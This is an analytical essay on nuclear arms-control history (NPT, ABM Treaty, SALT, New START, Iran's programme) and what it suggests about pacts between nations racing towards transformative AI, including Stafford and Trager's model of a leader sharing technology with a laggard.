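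Even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher with pacifist sympathies, called for the United States to threaten war. One listener remembered him arguing in a speech for a nuclear attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb. He reasoned that war between the two powers was bound to come and would be far more destructive once both had nuclear weapons. This is the logic of preventive attack that Fearon and Powell describe, applied by the side that was ahead and expected to lose its advantage.

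The United States had strong reasons not to attack the Soviet Union. The American public was tired of war. Soviet forces would probably have occupied much of Europe in response, and millions of people would have died. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and its planners did not know where many of the targets were.

American officials also misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In 1944 two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need about twenty. One war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Because officials expected to keep their advantage for years, they saw little urgency in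 a preventive attack and were less willing to trade the advantage away in a compromise.

Zaidi and Dafoe think an attack could have become a realistic option if American officials had been more alarmed about the Soviet programme and had known where its plants were. The Baruch Plan's survey and inspections might have revealed some of those locations, so Soviet fears about them were more than propaganda.

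### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty exchanged

In 1957, governments tried a less ambitious approach, founding the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to promote civilian nuclear energy and check that countries did not divert it to weapons. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), an essay that draws lessons about superintelligence from this history, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology.

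The Non-Proliferation Treaty built on the agency's work. Five countries had already tested nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The treaty let them keep their weapons for the time being, in return for a promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA inspections of their civilian nuclear work. Article IV gave them a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

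The Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise to share civilian technology was added late in the negotiations. Stafford and Trager (2022) recount in *The IAEA Solution* that by the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a draft meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which included no such promise. Countries without nuclear weapons objected that it would make them permanently inferior. The objectors included several countries that American intelligence had judged in 1958 to be capable of building a bomb within ten years. The two superpowers began to revise the draft in 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968.

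Dane Swango disputes that this was a trade. He argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping countries that renounced nuclear weapons, and was willing to help some that never joined the treaty. But he also describes how non-aligned countries and the superpowers' allies insisted on getting something in return for joining.

A country that cheats on the Non-Proliferation Treaty hopes to finish a bomb before inspectors notice. A member can also leave openly on three months' notice and keep everything it has learned. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A 2004 UN report estimated that at least 40 countries had the industry and science to build nuclear weapons at fairly short notice if the treaty's restraints no longer applied. These countries would be in a strong position if the treaty broke down, so it has to keep giving them reasons to stay.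 Civilian and military work are hardest to tell apart in uranium enrichment, because the same machines can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. Enrichment is the subject of the long dispute with Iran.

### Whether the technology helped or hindered the spread of weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear-armed countries might grow enormously within a decade. Today there are nine. The Non-Proliferation Treaty may be a large part of the reason there are so few, but many countries that could have built a bomb also had an American or Soviet promise of protection.

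The evidence on the effects of sharing civilian nuclear technology is mixed. Stafford and Trager cite studies by Matthew Kroenig, Matthew Fuhrmann, and Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow as evidence that countries receiving help with civilian nuclear work are more likely to seek and eventually acquire nuclear weapons. India, which never joined the treaty, used a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes to make the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion in 1974.

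But Fuhrmann also found that joining the treaty lowered the chance that a country would start a weapons programme. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that after India's nuclear explosion most of the main suppliers would help only countries that joined nonproliferation agreements, and that this persuaded some governments to sign.

These findings are compatible, because civilian technology can make a bomb easier to build while the conditions attached to it give a country a reason not to build one. It is hard to say which effect was larger, because countries choose whether to ask for help and whether to join the treaty. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to request a reactor, and one with no interest in a bomb gives up little by signing. But the change in suppliers' behaviour after 1974 suggests that technology is a much better inducement when countries must accept the restrictions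 before receiving it.

### Stafford and Trager's model

Stafford and Trager wanted to know whether two rivals could keep such a bargain with nobody to enforce it. In their model, two countries are racing towards "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation so much that the race is over. Each has a stock of AI knowledge, measured in units, and the leader starts G units ahead. Every period has four steps:

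1. Each country decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A country that does research has a probability ν of making a discovery, which adds a unit to its stock. It also has a probability φ of causing an accident or some other failure, which costs both countries λ.
3. If a discovery goes further than either country had gone before, there is a probability θ that it brings transformative AI and ends the race. Neither country knows in advance how far away that is.
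4. If the race is still on, the country that is ahead decides how much knowledge, if any, to give the other.

In every period, a unit of knowledge is worth α to a country if only that country has it, and α/2 to each country if both have it. The country that reaches transformative AI first gains τ in every later period, and the other loses κ. Both countries discount future payoffs by a factor of δ < 1 per period.

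Without an agreement, both countries may do research until one wins, or the country that is behind (the laggard) may give up once the gap is too wide.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older unit of knowledge, so the gap stays the same. The leader does not share the final discovery, which is transformative AI. If the laggard does any research, or the leader makes a discovery and shares nothing, the pact ends for good and they race.

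By keeping the pact, the laggard saves the cost of research and still acquires knowledge almost as fast as it could on its own. It also suffers fewer accidents, because only one country is experimenting and the technology it receives has already been tried. In exchange, it gives up its chance of winning the race. The further behind it is, the smaller that chance, so the pact appeals more to a distant laggard than to a close one.

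The leader, by contrast, is tempted to keep each discovery to itself, because sharing a unit of knowledge halves what the leader earns from it. But if it doesn't share, the laggard starts to race, both countries suffer more accidents, and the leader might lose. That danger is greater when the laggard is close behind, so a leader far in front has less reason to share.

Because the pact keeps the gap from growing, the laggard can threaten to resume the race as credibly after many years as on the first day. The leader cannot use the period of cooperation to pull away and then stop sharing.

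### How wide the gap can be

The main result of *The IAEA Solution* is that when the rewards of coming first are high, rivals can sometimes avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. The exact condition depends on α, the value of ordinary AI advances:

- If α is at or below a certain threshold, α*, there is always some gap beyond which the laggard can stay out of the race. Either research no longer pays for it, or accidents are costly enough that the leader will share technology to prevent them.
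- If α is somewhat above that threshold, the pact can hold only when G′ ≤ G ≤ G″, where G′ is at least 1. Outside that range, both countries race until one wins.

Stafford and Trager derived the second result partly by computation. It also requires that discoveries are frequent enough (a high ν), that each is unlikely enough to be transformative (a low θ), and that the difference between winning and losing (τ + κ) is large enough. If α is too high, the result doesn't hold for any gap.

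In one of their examples, a country that does research makes a discovery in 40 per cent of periods, and one in ten discoveries at the frontier brings transformative AI. A unit of knowledge is worth 0.9 per period, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth −4. Each country that does research causes expected accident damage of 0.25 per period to both countries, and δ is 0.95. Solving the model with these values gives the results below. Gains are measured against one period's research cost, and a negative number means a country does better by breaking the pact.

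| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning an open race | Laggard's gain from keeping the pact | Leader's gain from keeping the pact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | 3.1 | Laggard starts to race |
| 2 | 24% | 2.2 | 0.8 | Pact holds |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | −0.5 | Leader stops sharing |

A laggard one step behind has better than a one in three chance of winning, so it won't give up that chance by joining the pact. If the gap is three steps, a leader that keeps its latest discovery moves four steps ahead. This cuts the laggard's chance to about 12 per cent, and the leader would rather accept that risk than join the pact. Both sides prefer the pact only when the gap is two steps.

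Other values allow a wider range, but this example shows why the idea could be hard to apply. Governments cannot count AI discoveries the way the model does, and two rivals could easily disagree by more than one step about who is ahead and by how much.

Lowering the stakes can also remove the leader's reason to cooperate. If the penalty for losing the race is 1 instead of 4, the pact fails whatever the gap between the leader and the laggard. The laggard would accept it however close the race was, but the leader doesn't fear losing enough to share anything. This differs from the earlier worked example about war, where shrinking the prize made peace easier.

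### Cheating, and paying with money instead

Stafford and Trager also tested the pact when one side cannot see what the other is doing. In one version, the laggard can do research in secret, but it cannot make much use of its discoveries without revealing itself, and an accident would expose it. For some values of the model's parameters, the laggard would cheat, so the leader refuses to share its technology. But if transformative AI is probably far off, or if accidents are likely or harmful, secret research is not worthwhile and the pact can hold without inspection.

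In another version, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has made a discovery, so the leader has to share a unit of knowledge on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but the leader may have a run of bad luck and have nothing left to share. The laggard cannot tell this from cheating, so the pact collapses even though nobody has broken it.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race, which seems simpler than giving it technology, can fail because the gap then grows. As the laggard falls behind, the leader has less to fear from it and will pay less. Eventually the laggard would be too far behind to bother racing, so the leader could stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will start to race before that point, and a leader that foresees that will stop paying even sooner. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, so the deal fails from the day it is signed. A single large payment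 does no better, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

This makes offering technology better than offering payments when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far away. With other parameter values, payments also work, and in some cases only payments do.

In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard can race or abstain but cannot sabotage or attack. They leave those options for later work, which is an important omission here. Under the pact the leader is certain to win in the end, and in the example the laggard then loses 4 in every period forever. The laggard accepts because a race would be worse, but a country that could destroy the leader's programme might prefer to do that. The pact can therefore remove the reason to race without removing the reason for a preventive attack, unless the leader also limits what it will do with its victory.

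Stafford and Trager think the negotiations of the 1960s fit their theory. The superpowers offered civilian technology because several countries were close enough to a bomb to worry them, and most of the others were far enough away to accept. The theory might also explain why India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, if they were too close to a bomb or wanted one too much. But West Germany and Japan also had the means to build a bomb, and both joined. They had American protection, which the model does not include.

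### Separating the benefits of AI from the capability withheld

The nuclear bargain depended on a physical dividing line between civilian and military use. A country can run a power station without making bomb-grade uranium or separating plutonium, and inspectors can look for both. In 1946, American planners had hoped for an even better dividing line, "denatured" fuel that would work in a reactor but not in a bomb, but this turned out to be technically impossible. An AI developer that tries to remove a system's dangerous abilities before sharing it is attempting something similar.

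The line is harder to draw for AI because the same system can do many kinds of work. A power station does not help its owner design a bomb, but an AI system that can write software and run experiments could help its owner build a more powerful AI system, even if the leader had supplied it for medicine or education.

Stafford and Trager do not assume that the two can be kept apart. In their model, the knowledge the leader shares lies at an earlier point on the same path to transformative AI as the knowledge it withholds. The pact keeps the laggard behind the leader, but the laggard's abilities keep growing. If the pact broke down after ten years, the two countries would resume the race with much more powerful technology than they had when they stopped. The model leaves out this danger because the chance that the next discovery will be transformative stays constant.

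Another option, which Stafford and Trager mention in a footnote, is to let the laggard use AI systems over a network without learning how they work. This would separate the benefits from the know-how much better. But the leader could cut off access at any time, and the gap in knowledge would grow in the meantime, so the arrangement would probably break down as cash payments do. The benefits that are safest for the leader to share therefore leave the laggard dependent, while those that preserve the laggard's bargaining power also help it to race.

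The leader must also be able to withhold what it is offering. The main nuclear suppliers could attach conditions to their help after 1974 because there were few of them and governments controlled the trade. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies do most AI development, and that AI is more international and more widely held than nuclear technology was. If a country can buy or download a similar system elsewhere, it has no reason to give up anything in exchange for the leader's.

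Recent government offers of AI technology have not required recipients to stay out of the race for superintelligence. In July 2025 the United States set up a programme to export complete packages of American AI technology, and China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that would help spread the benefits of AI, especially to poorer countries. Both governments were seeking partners and customers, whereas a pact would work only if the leaders' closest rivals abstained.

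Sharing profits, as some have proposed for AI companies, would avoid handing over any capability. But between countries, the leader would have less and less reason to keep paying as its rival fell behind, which is the problem Stafford and Trager found with payments.

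## The ABM Treaty and agreeing to stay vulnerable

The Non-Proliferation Treaty required most of its members to remain weaker than the countries that already had the bomb. By the late 1960s neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could demand this of the other, because each could already destroy the other in a nuclear war. In the ABM Treaty of May 1972, each gave up almost all defence against the other's long-range missiles, so that neither could start a nuclear war and expect to survive it. Strategists call this condition mutual assured destruction, meaning that each side could still destroy its rival after suffering the worst attack the rival could make. Some proposals for AI would similarly leave each country's AI projects open to sabotage or its data centres open to destruction.

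### How a shield can invite an attack

Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy all but 100 of the other's. The victim would fire those 100 at the attacker's cities, and fear of this keeps both countries from attacking. Now suppose one of them builds a defence that can stop 100 missiles. If its rival fires all 1,000, 900 still get through, so the defence hardly helps. But if the country with the defence attacks first, it can stop all 100 missiles the victim has left.

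If both countries have such a defence, whoever fires first escapes unharmed, and they are in the position of Fearon's two gunslingers. Even if only one has it, the other has a reason to launch its missiles at the first warning of an attack, and warnings can be false. The country without the defence could also build more missiles. If a tenth of them still survived an attack, it would need 2,000 instead of 1,000 to have 200 left, so it would have to add 1,000 missiles to offset 100 interceptors (the missiles that shoot down incoming ones).

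These figures overstate how well the defence would work. If each interceptor worked 80 per cent of the time, 20 missiles would still land, and almost no gain would justify losing 20 cities. A leader would probably gamble on such a defence only if war already seemed certain. But the other side's planners could not know how well the defence would work, so they had to prepare for it to work well.

Interceptors that protect missile silos instead of cities make a first strike less attractive. They might save 100 missiles, and the victim would then have 200 left to fire back. Russian Life (2007) recounts that the United States had already dropped a plan for a thin defence of some cities and begun to defend its missile fields.

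### The agreements of 1972 and 1974

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (ABM Treaty, 1972) banned missile defence of a whole country. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defence sites each, one around the capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors per site. The sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart. In 1974 a protocol cut the allowance to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States kept the one at its missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota, but closed that defence site in 1976.

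The treaty also banned preparations for a national defence. Factories can make interceptors fairly quickly, but the large radars that guide them take years to build, so the treaty limited the radars too. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, which made them of little use for defending the interior. Neither side could develop or test defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. Either side could leave on six months' notice, but would then need years of visible work to build a national defence.

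In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. In 1989 the Soviet Union admitted that the radar, which had never come into operation, broke the ABM Treaty, and agreed to dismantle it.

A second agreement signed the same day, the *Interim Agreement*, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Both agreements came out of the American–Soviet Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I. The limits below come from the text of the *Interim Agreement*, reproduced by The Aerospace Corporation (2021).

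| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based long-range missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Launchers on submarines at signing | 656 | 740 |
| Most launchers allowed on submarines | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

A country could add submarine launchers only if it dismantled the same number of older ones. The Soviet Union got the higher limits because it was still building. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it was adding about 200 land-based missiles a year, while the United States had added none since 1967 but led in bombers and warheads. In effect, the Soviet Union stopped adding launchers and the United States stopped building a defence.

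The American delegation considered this incomplete. It stated that the next talks should reduce the threat to each side's retaliatory missiles, and that the United States could have grounds for leaving the ABM Treaty if the two sides did not agree on fuller limits within five years. In the example above, a first strike is tempting only because it destroys 900 missiles before the defence has to stop any.

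### A promise not to sabotage

Under both agreements, each side would check the other by "national technical means", chiefly satellites, rather than by sending inspectors. Each side therefore promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide things from it.

Both countries had worked on weapons that could destroy satellites, and each could have tried to disable the other's monitoring satellites to hide a breach of the treaty's limits. They agreed not to sabotage these satellites, and set up a joint commission to discuss doubts about compliance. Its tasks included cases of unintended interference, so that a stray signal or a failed satellite need not start a crisis.

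Neither side had much to gain by breaking this promise. A country knows at once when its satellite stops working, and it can retaliate in kind. Interference would also have been dangerous, because satellites give warning of attack as well as counting silos. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* points out that if an early-warning satellite stopped working, analysts could suspect that an attack had begun. But the promise protected only the means of checking the agreements, not the missiles or the factories that made them.

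### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that rivals seldom agree to limit their arms, even though an arms race is as wasteful as a war, because inspectors would learn more than whether a country is complying. Fear of cheating alone does not explain why agreements are rare, since a country can prove its compliance by letting inspectors look wherever they like.

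In their model, one country may arm in secret while a rival watches. Write q for the chance that a secret programme succeeds in any one period, c for what the programme costs per period, and m for the chance that the rival detects it before it succeeds. G is how much better off the cheat is with the finished weapon than if the rival catches it without one, S is what a deal saves the two countries together, and δ is again the weight on the next period. If the rival relies on its own spies and satellites, a deal can hold when

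δ[q + m(1 − q)]S ≥ δqG − c.

The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose when the rival finds out, either by detecting the programme or seeing the finished weapon.

Suppose δ is 0.95, c is 5, G is 100 and S is 20. If a secret programme has a one in ten chance of succeeding each period, the rival needs only a 15 per cent chance of detecting it. If the programme has a one in five chance, the rival needs 67 per cent. Doubling the weapon's value has much the same effect as doubling the programme's chance of success. With G at 200 and a one in ten chance of success, the rival needs 71 per cent. This is why the naval powers could limit battleships without inspectors. They would have needed inspections to limit aircraft, because factories could produce them quickly and they looked much like civilian ones, and Britain feared that inspections would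 reveal how weak its forces were.

When spies and satellites can't show whether a country is arming, inspectors can. But a visit to a military base also shows a rival how to attack it. The more access inspectors get, the more the rival could gain by using what they learn, and at some point it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. Sometimes any inspection thorough enough to prove compliance is therefore too dangerous to accept. If inspectors learned only whether the country was arming, some deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon.

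Coe and Vaynman find this problem in 1990s Iraq. To rule out hidden weapons, inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that guarded him, while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American intelligence had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the inspectors even after he had suspended his weapons programmes, and American officials took this as a sign that he still had something to hide.

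### Why satellites could count silos

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, bombers and missile defences, with each side allowing the other's inspectors onto its territory. The Soviet Union refused. According to a secret American paper from 1963, which Coe and Vaynman cite, the Soviets mainly feared that inspections would reveal targets for an attack on their forces. American officials did not want Soviet inspectors in American missile factories either.

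By the time of SALT I, satellites had removed the need for inspectors. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and takes a long time to build, so it shows up in photographs from space. The missile inside does not, so the negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles. An attacker could use a photograph of a silo to aim at it, but the satellites were taking those photographs anyway, so the agreement revealed little new. Submarines suited this method even better, because satellites could count them in port but could not follow them under water.

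Better satellites were probably only part of the reason the second attempt succeeded. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union far behind, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge, but by 1972 it had more launchers than the United States.

Mobile missiles were harder to count because they could move at night. SALT I left them out. When the two countries agreed in 1987 to eliminate their intermediate-range land-based missiles, they needed inspectors. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. It proposed instead that inspectors watch one missile factory, using a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was banned without revealing how the permitted ones worked.

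### The warheads left out

SALT I did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry. The United States had been developing missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, partly to overwhelm Soviet defences. According to *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia entry, the talks began a year late, in 1969, and in the meantime the Americans successfully tested these missiles, five years ahead of the Soviet Union. They were reluctant to give up this lead. Verification was also a problem because satellite images could not show what was inside a missile's nose, and American officials had worried in 1964 that inspectors checking for extra warheads would learn design secrets.

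The omission mattered because multiple warheads make a first strike easier. Suppose a warhead has a 70 per cent chance of destroying a silo. A country that fires 1,000 single-warhead missiles at 1,000 silos leaves about 300 intact and has no missiles left. With three warheads on each missile, it can aim two at every silo, leave only about 90 intact, and keep a third of its missiles in reserve. The treaty limited missile defences, which could also have helped a first strike succeed, but the freeze still allowed countries to add warheads because doing so did not change the number of launchers.

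In 1974 the two governments agreed on a ceiling of 1,320 launchers and bombers with multiple warheads, but by then both had reason to want a great many of them. The US Senate never approved SALT II, the treaty that included such a ceiling.

### How the limits ended

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it left in June 2002. His administration wanted a defence against a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. The United States has since built a few dozen interceptors, far too few to stop a Russian attack, or even to stop the missiles that would probably survive an American attack on Russia. Russian planners also have to consider what the system might become. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a defence of the whole country and on interceptors in space, both of which the treaty had banned.

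The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces was New START, signed in 2010. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, and the two exchanged about 2,000 notifications annually, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty*. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, but *After New START* (2026) reports that American officials still judged Russia to be within the limits until the treaty ended.

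In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year, without verification, if the United States did the same. Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. This left the two countries with no binding limits on their deployed long-range weapons (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Trump said he wanted a better treaty that included China, but China had refused to join.

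Hours after the treaty expired, the two governments agreed to restore high-level talks between their armed forces, The Moscow Times (2026) reported. But negotiations on a successor had not begun by late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday". On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but sets no limits or timetable. Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That morning, however, Trump said China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China stopped its build-up.

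New START limited deployed warheads but not those in storage, so the United States and Russia can put more warheads on missiles they already have. The navies of 1922 kept no such reserve.

The promise to leave monitoring satellites alone also lapsed with New START. CSIS's *A New Era* cites an American intelligence report that Russia is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon for use against other satellites. In *Inspections Without Inspectors*, the Federation of American Scientists proposes an interim agreement that would restore the promise and the old limits. Each country would expose its launchers at agreed times for the other's satellites to count, so neither would have to admit inspectors.

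### Did the treaties keep the peace?

The case for the treaties is that the two superpowers never fought each other directly, although they were enemies for more than forty years and came close to war over Cuba. Each knew it could not win. On this view, the ABM Treaty kept it that way by stopping either side from building a missile shield that might have tempted it to strike, and it made later cuts in warheads possible. The Nuclear Threat Initiative credits the series of treaties with helping to reduce the world's stock of warheads from 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000.

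Sceptics reply that the treaties recorded a balance that already existed. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), following the strategist Colin Gray, argues that hostile states do not limit the weapons they think essential to their aims, and that Washington tends to overlook violations to keep negotiations going. PRIO's *Lamentations for the New START Treaty are immaterial* says that New START never hindered Russia's weapons programmes. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, finds that the search for a stable balance cannot by itself explain the Cold War talks, because the superpowers also used arms control to preserve their joint dominance over other countries.

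The timeline supports the sceptics on several points. Neither country had a defence that could stop a large attack before 1972, so both were already vulnerable when they signed the treaty, and they have remained so for more than twenty years since the United States withdrew. The United States closed its one permitted site after operating it for a few months, which suggests that it would not have built many more. The world's stock of warheads kept growing for over a decade after SALT I, and the deepest cuts came as the Cold War was ending.

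But the fact that both sides were vulnerable in 1972 did not guarantee that they would still be vulnerable in 1985. Without the treaty, each side would have had to plan for the defences its rival might build over the next ten years, and the cheapest response was to build more warheads. Nobody can say how many more they would have built. The effect of the monitoring rules is easier to judge, because the military balance did not provide the same protection. Satellites could count silos without a treaty, but only an agreement made it a violation to blind the satellites or hide the silos.

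## Sabotage, agreement and war over Iran's nuclear programme

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits on their weapons knowing that each could destroy the other. Iran has never been able to destroy its main opponents. Saboteurs, by most accounts American and Israeli, damaged its nuclear programme around 2010. In 2015 six governments negotiated an agreement with Iran to limit the programme, and the United States abandoned it three years later. Israel and the United States bombed the programme in June 2025 and went to war with Iran in February 2026. In December 2026 Iran probably still has most of the uranium that the bombing was supposed to deal with, and inspectors have not seen it for a year and a half.

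### Why the level of enrichment matters

Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb usually needs about 90 per cent. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas at high speed, and most of the work comes at the start, when there is the most unwanted material to separate. Reaching 3.67 per cent takes roughly 60 per cent of the work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium. Reaching 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of that work, and reaching 60 per cent takes about 98 per cent.

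Breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It depends on how many centrifuges the country has, how fast they enrich uranium, and how much enriched uranium it has stockpiled. It doesn't include the time needed to build the weapon itself, which could add months or more.

### Sabotage before 2015

The best-known sabotage, by the computer program Stuxnet, came to light in 2010. David Albright and two colleagues estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of the nearly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's main enrichment plant, at Natanz. The number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell from about 4,900 in mid-2009 to about 3,800 in early 2010. In November 2010 the whole plant stopped briefly.

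American officials told the journalist David Sanger that the campaign had set Iran back by eighteen months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka studied the inspectors' figures and thought the effect was much smaller, because the remaining machines worked better and the plant produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009. Both views could be partly right, since Iran might have expanded faster without the sabotage. Even so, Iran replaced the broken machines, tightened security and expanded to about 19,000 centrifuges by 2013. It also began enriching to 20 per cent in 2010, though the immediate reason was the failure of a deal to supply fuel for a research reactor.

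Sanger reported that the Americans also wanted the sabotage to persuade Israel that it did not need to bomb Iran. If so, a modest delay may have been worth more than the number of broken centrifuges suggests.

### The agreement of 2015

Iran signed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It took effect the following January.

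| | Before the agreement | Limit | Planned length of limit | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges installed | about 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich | 10 years | about 20,000, many of them faster models |
| Highest enrichment | 20% (until 2014) | 3.67% | 15 years | 60% |
| Enriched uranium, by weight of uranium | about 7,000 kg | 203 kg | 15 years | 9,875 kg |
| Breakout time | 2–3 months | at least a year | 10 years | less than two weeks |

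Iran sent most of its enriched uranium to Russia and stored its surplus centrifuges under seal. It also filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete so that the reactor could not be used to make plutonium. *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities* (Bunn, 2026) describes the inspections as going far beyond the usual ones. Inspectors monitored the enrichment plants continuously, and could track the production of centrifuge parts for 20 years and the supply of uranium ore for 25. To cheat in secret, Iran would therefore have needed hidden sources of uranium and centrifuges as well as a hidden plant. Iran and the inspectors had at most 24 days to settle any request to visit a suspicious site that Iran had not declared.

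In return, the United Nations, the European Union and the United States lifted most of their nuclear-related sanctions. Iran regained access to about $100 billion held abroad, though the US Treasury thought Iran could freely spend about half of that. Iran's oil exports roughly doubled.

The negotiators found a way around the veto, which had occupied much of the 1946 talks. Under an arrangement governments called "snapback", UN sanctions would return 30 days after any signatory complained that Iran was seriously violating the deal, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia or China could not use a veto to protect Iran from sanctions, because vetoing the resolution to keep them lifted would bring them back.

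Critics worried more about some of the agreement's dates than about its limits. The right to snapback was to expire in October 2025, the cap on centrifuges would begin to ease in January 2026, and the caps on enrichment and the stockpile would lapse in 2031. President Obama acknowledged that by about the thirteenth year Iran's breakout time might have shrunk almost to zero. Supporters replied that Iran would still belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and have inspectors on its territory, and that an attack would remain possible later. In terms of Powell's inequality, the agreement slowed a shift in power but did not prevent it.

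### The American exit

In March 2015, during the negotiations, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders warning that the next president could revoke the deal "with the stroke of a pen". Obama did not have the votes to ratify a treaty, so the agreement was a political commitment rather than a treaty. President Trump left it in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran to be within the limits. He objected that the agreement had expiry dates and did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad.

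Leaving the deal did little harm to the United States at first. Iran was in a much weaker position in the short run if the deal collapsed. American sanctions could return within months and deter companies from doing business with Iran, even those from countries that still supported the deal. Iran had given up its stockpile of enriched uranium and would need a long time to rebuild it. The long breakout time reassured the Americans that they would have a year to respond if Iran cheated, but it also meant that they could break the deal without facing an Iranian bomb the next month.

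Iran kept to the limits for a year while the European signatories tried and failed to make up for its losses. It then exceeded the limits in stages, starting with the one on the size of its stockpile in July 2019. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran's breakout time had fallen from about twelve months in 2018 to about twelve days.

President Biden spent more than a year negotiating to revive the agreement. Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it again, which Biden could not give. The talks also stalled over the inspectors' questions about traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. The questions were mostly about old activity, but they gave some support to critics who had said Iran was hiding part of its past.

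### Sabotage again

Sabotage resumed on a larger scale after the United States left the nuclear deal, and Iran responded much more openly than it had in 2010. In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a building at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. In November gunmen killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist Western governments regarded as the father of Iran's earlier weapons work. Within days the Iranian parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 per cent and fewer inspections unless sanctions ended.

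In April 2021 another attack cut the power at Natanz. Intelligence officials told reporters that restoring production might take nine months. Two days after the attack, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, a level it had never tried before, and it was doing so by the end of that week. Uranium that pure could shorten Iran's breakout time even with fewer working centrifuges.

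The attacks also damaged monitoring of the programme. In June 2021 saboteurs struck a workshop that made centrifuge parts and wrecked one of the inspectors' cameras. Iran then kept the inspectors out of the workshop for months. In February it had already stopped applying the Additional Protocol, the agreement that gave them wider access. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors have had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since then and cannot tell how many centrifuges it has, a gap in their knowledge that began four years before the bombing.

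### The strikes of June 2025 and the war of 2026

Iran and the United States began new talks in April 2025. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations over undeclared nuclear material, and on the same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June. Israel attacked Iran that morning, and the United States joined on 22 June, bombing the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan.

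The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working, but it was less effective against stored uranium. Iran kept much of that uranium in tunnels at Isfahan, where American forces targeted the entrances to block access, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran*.

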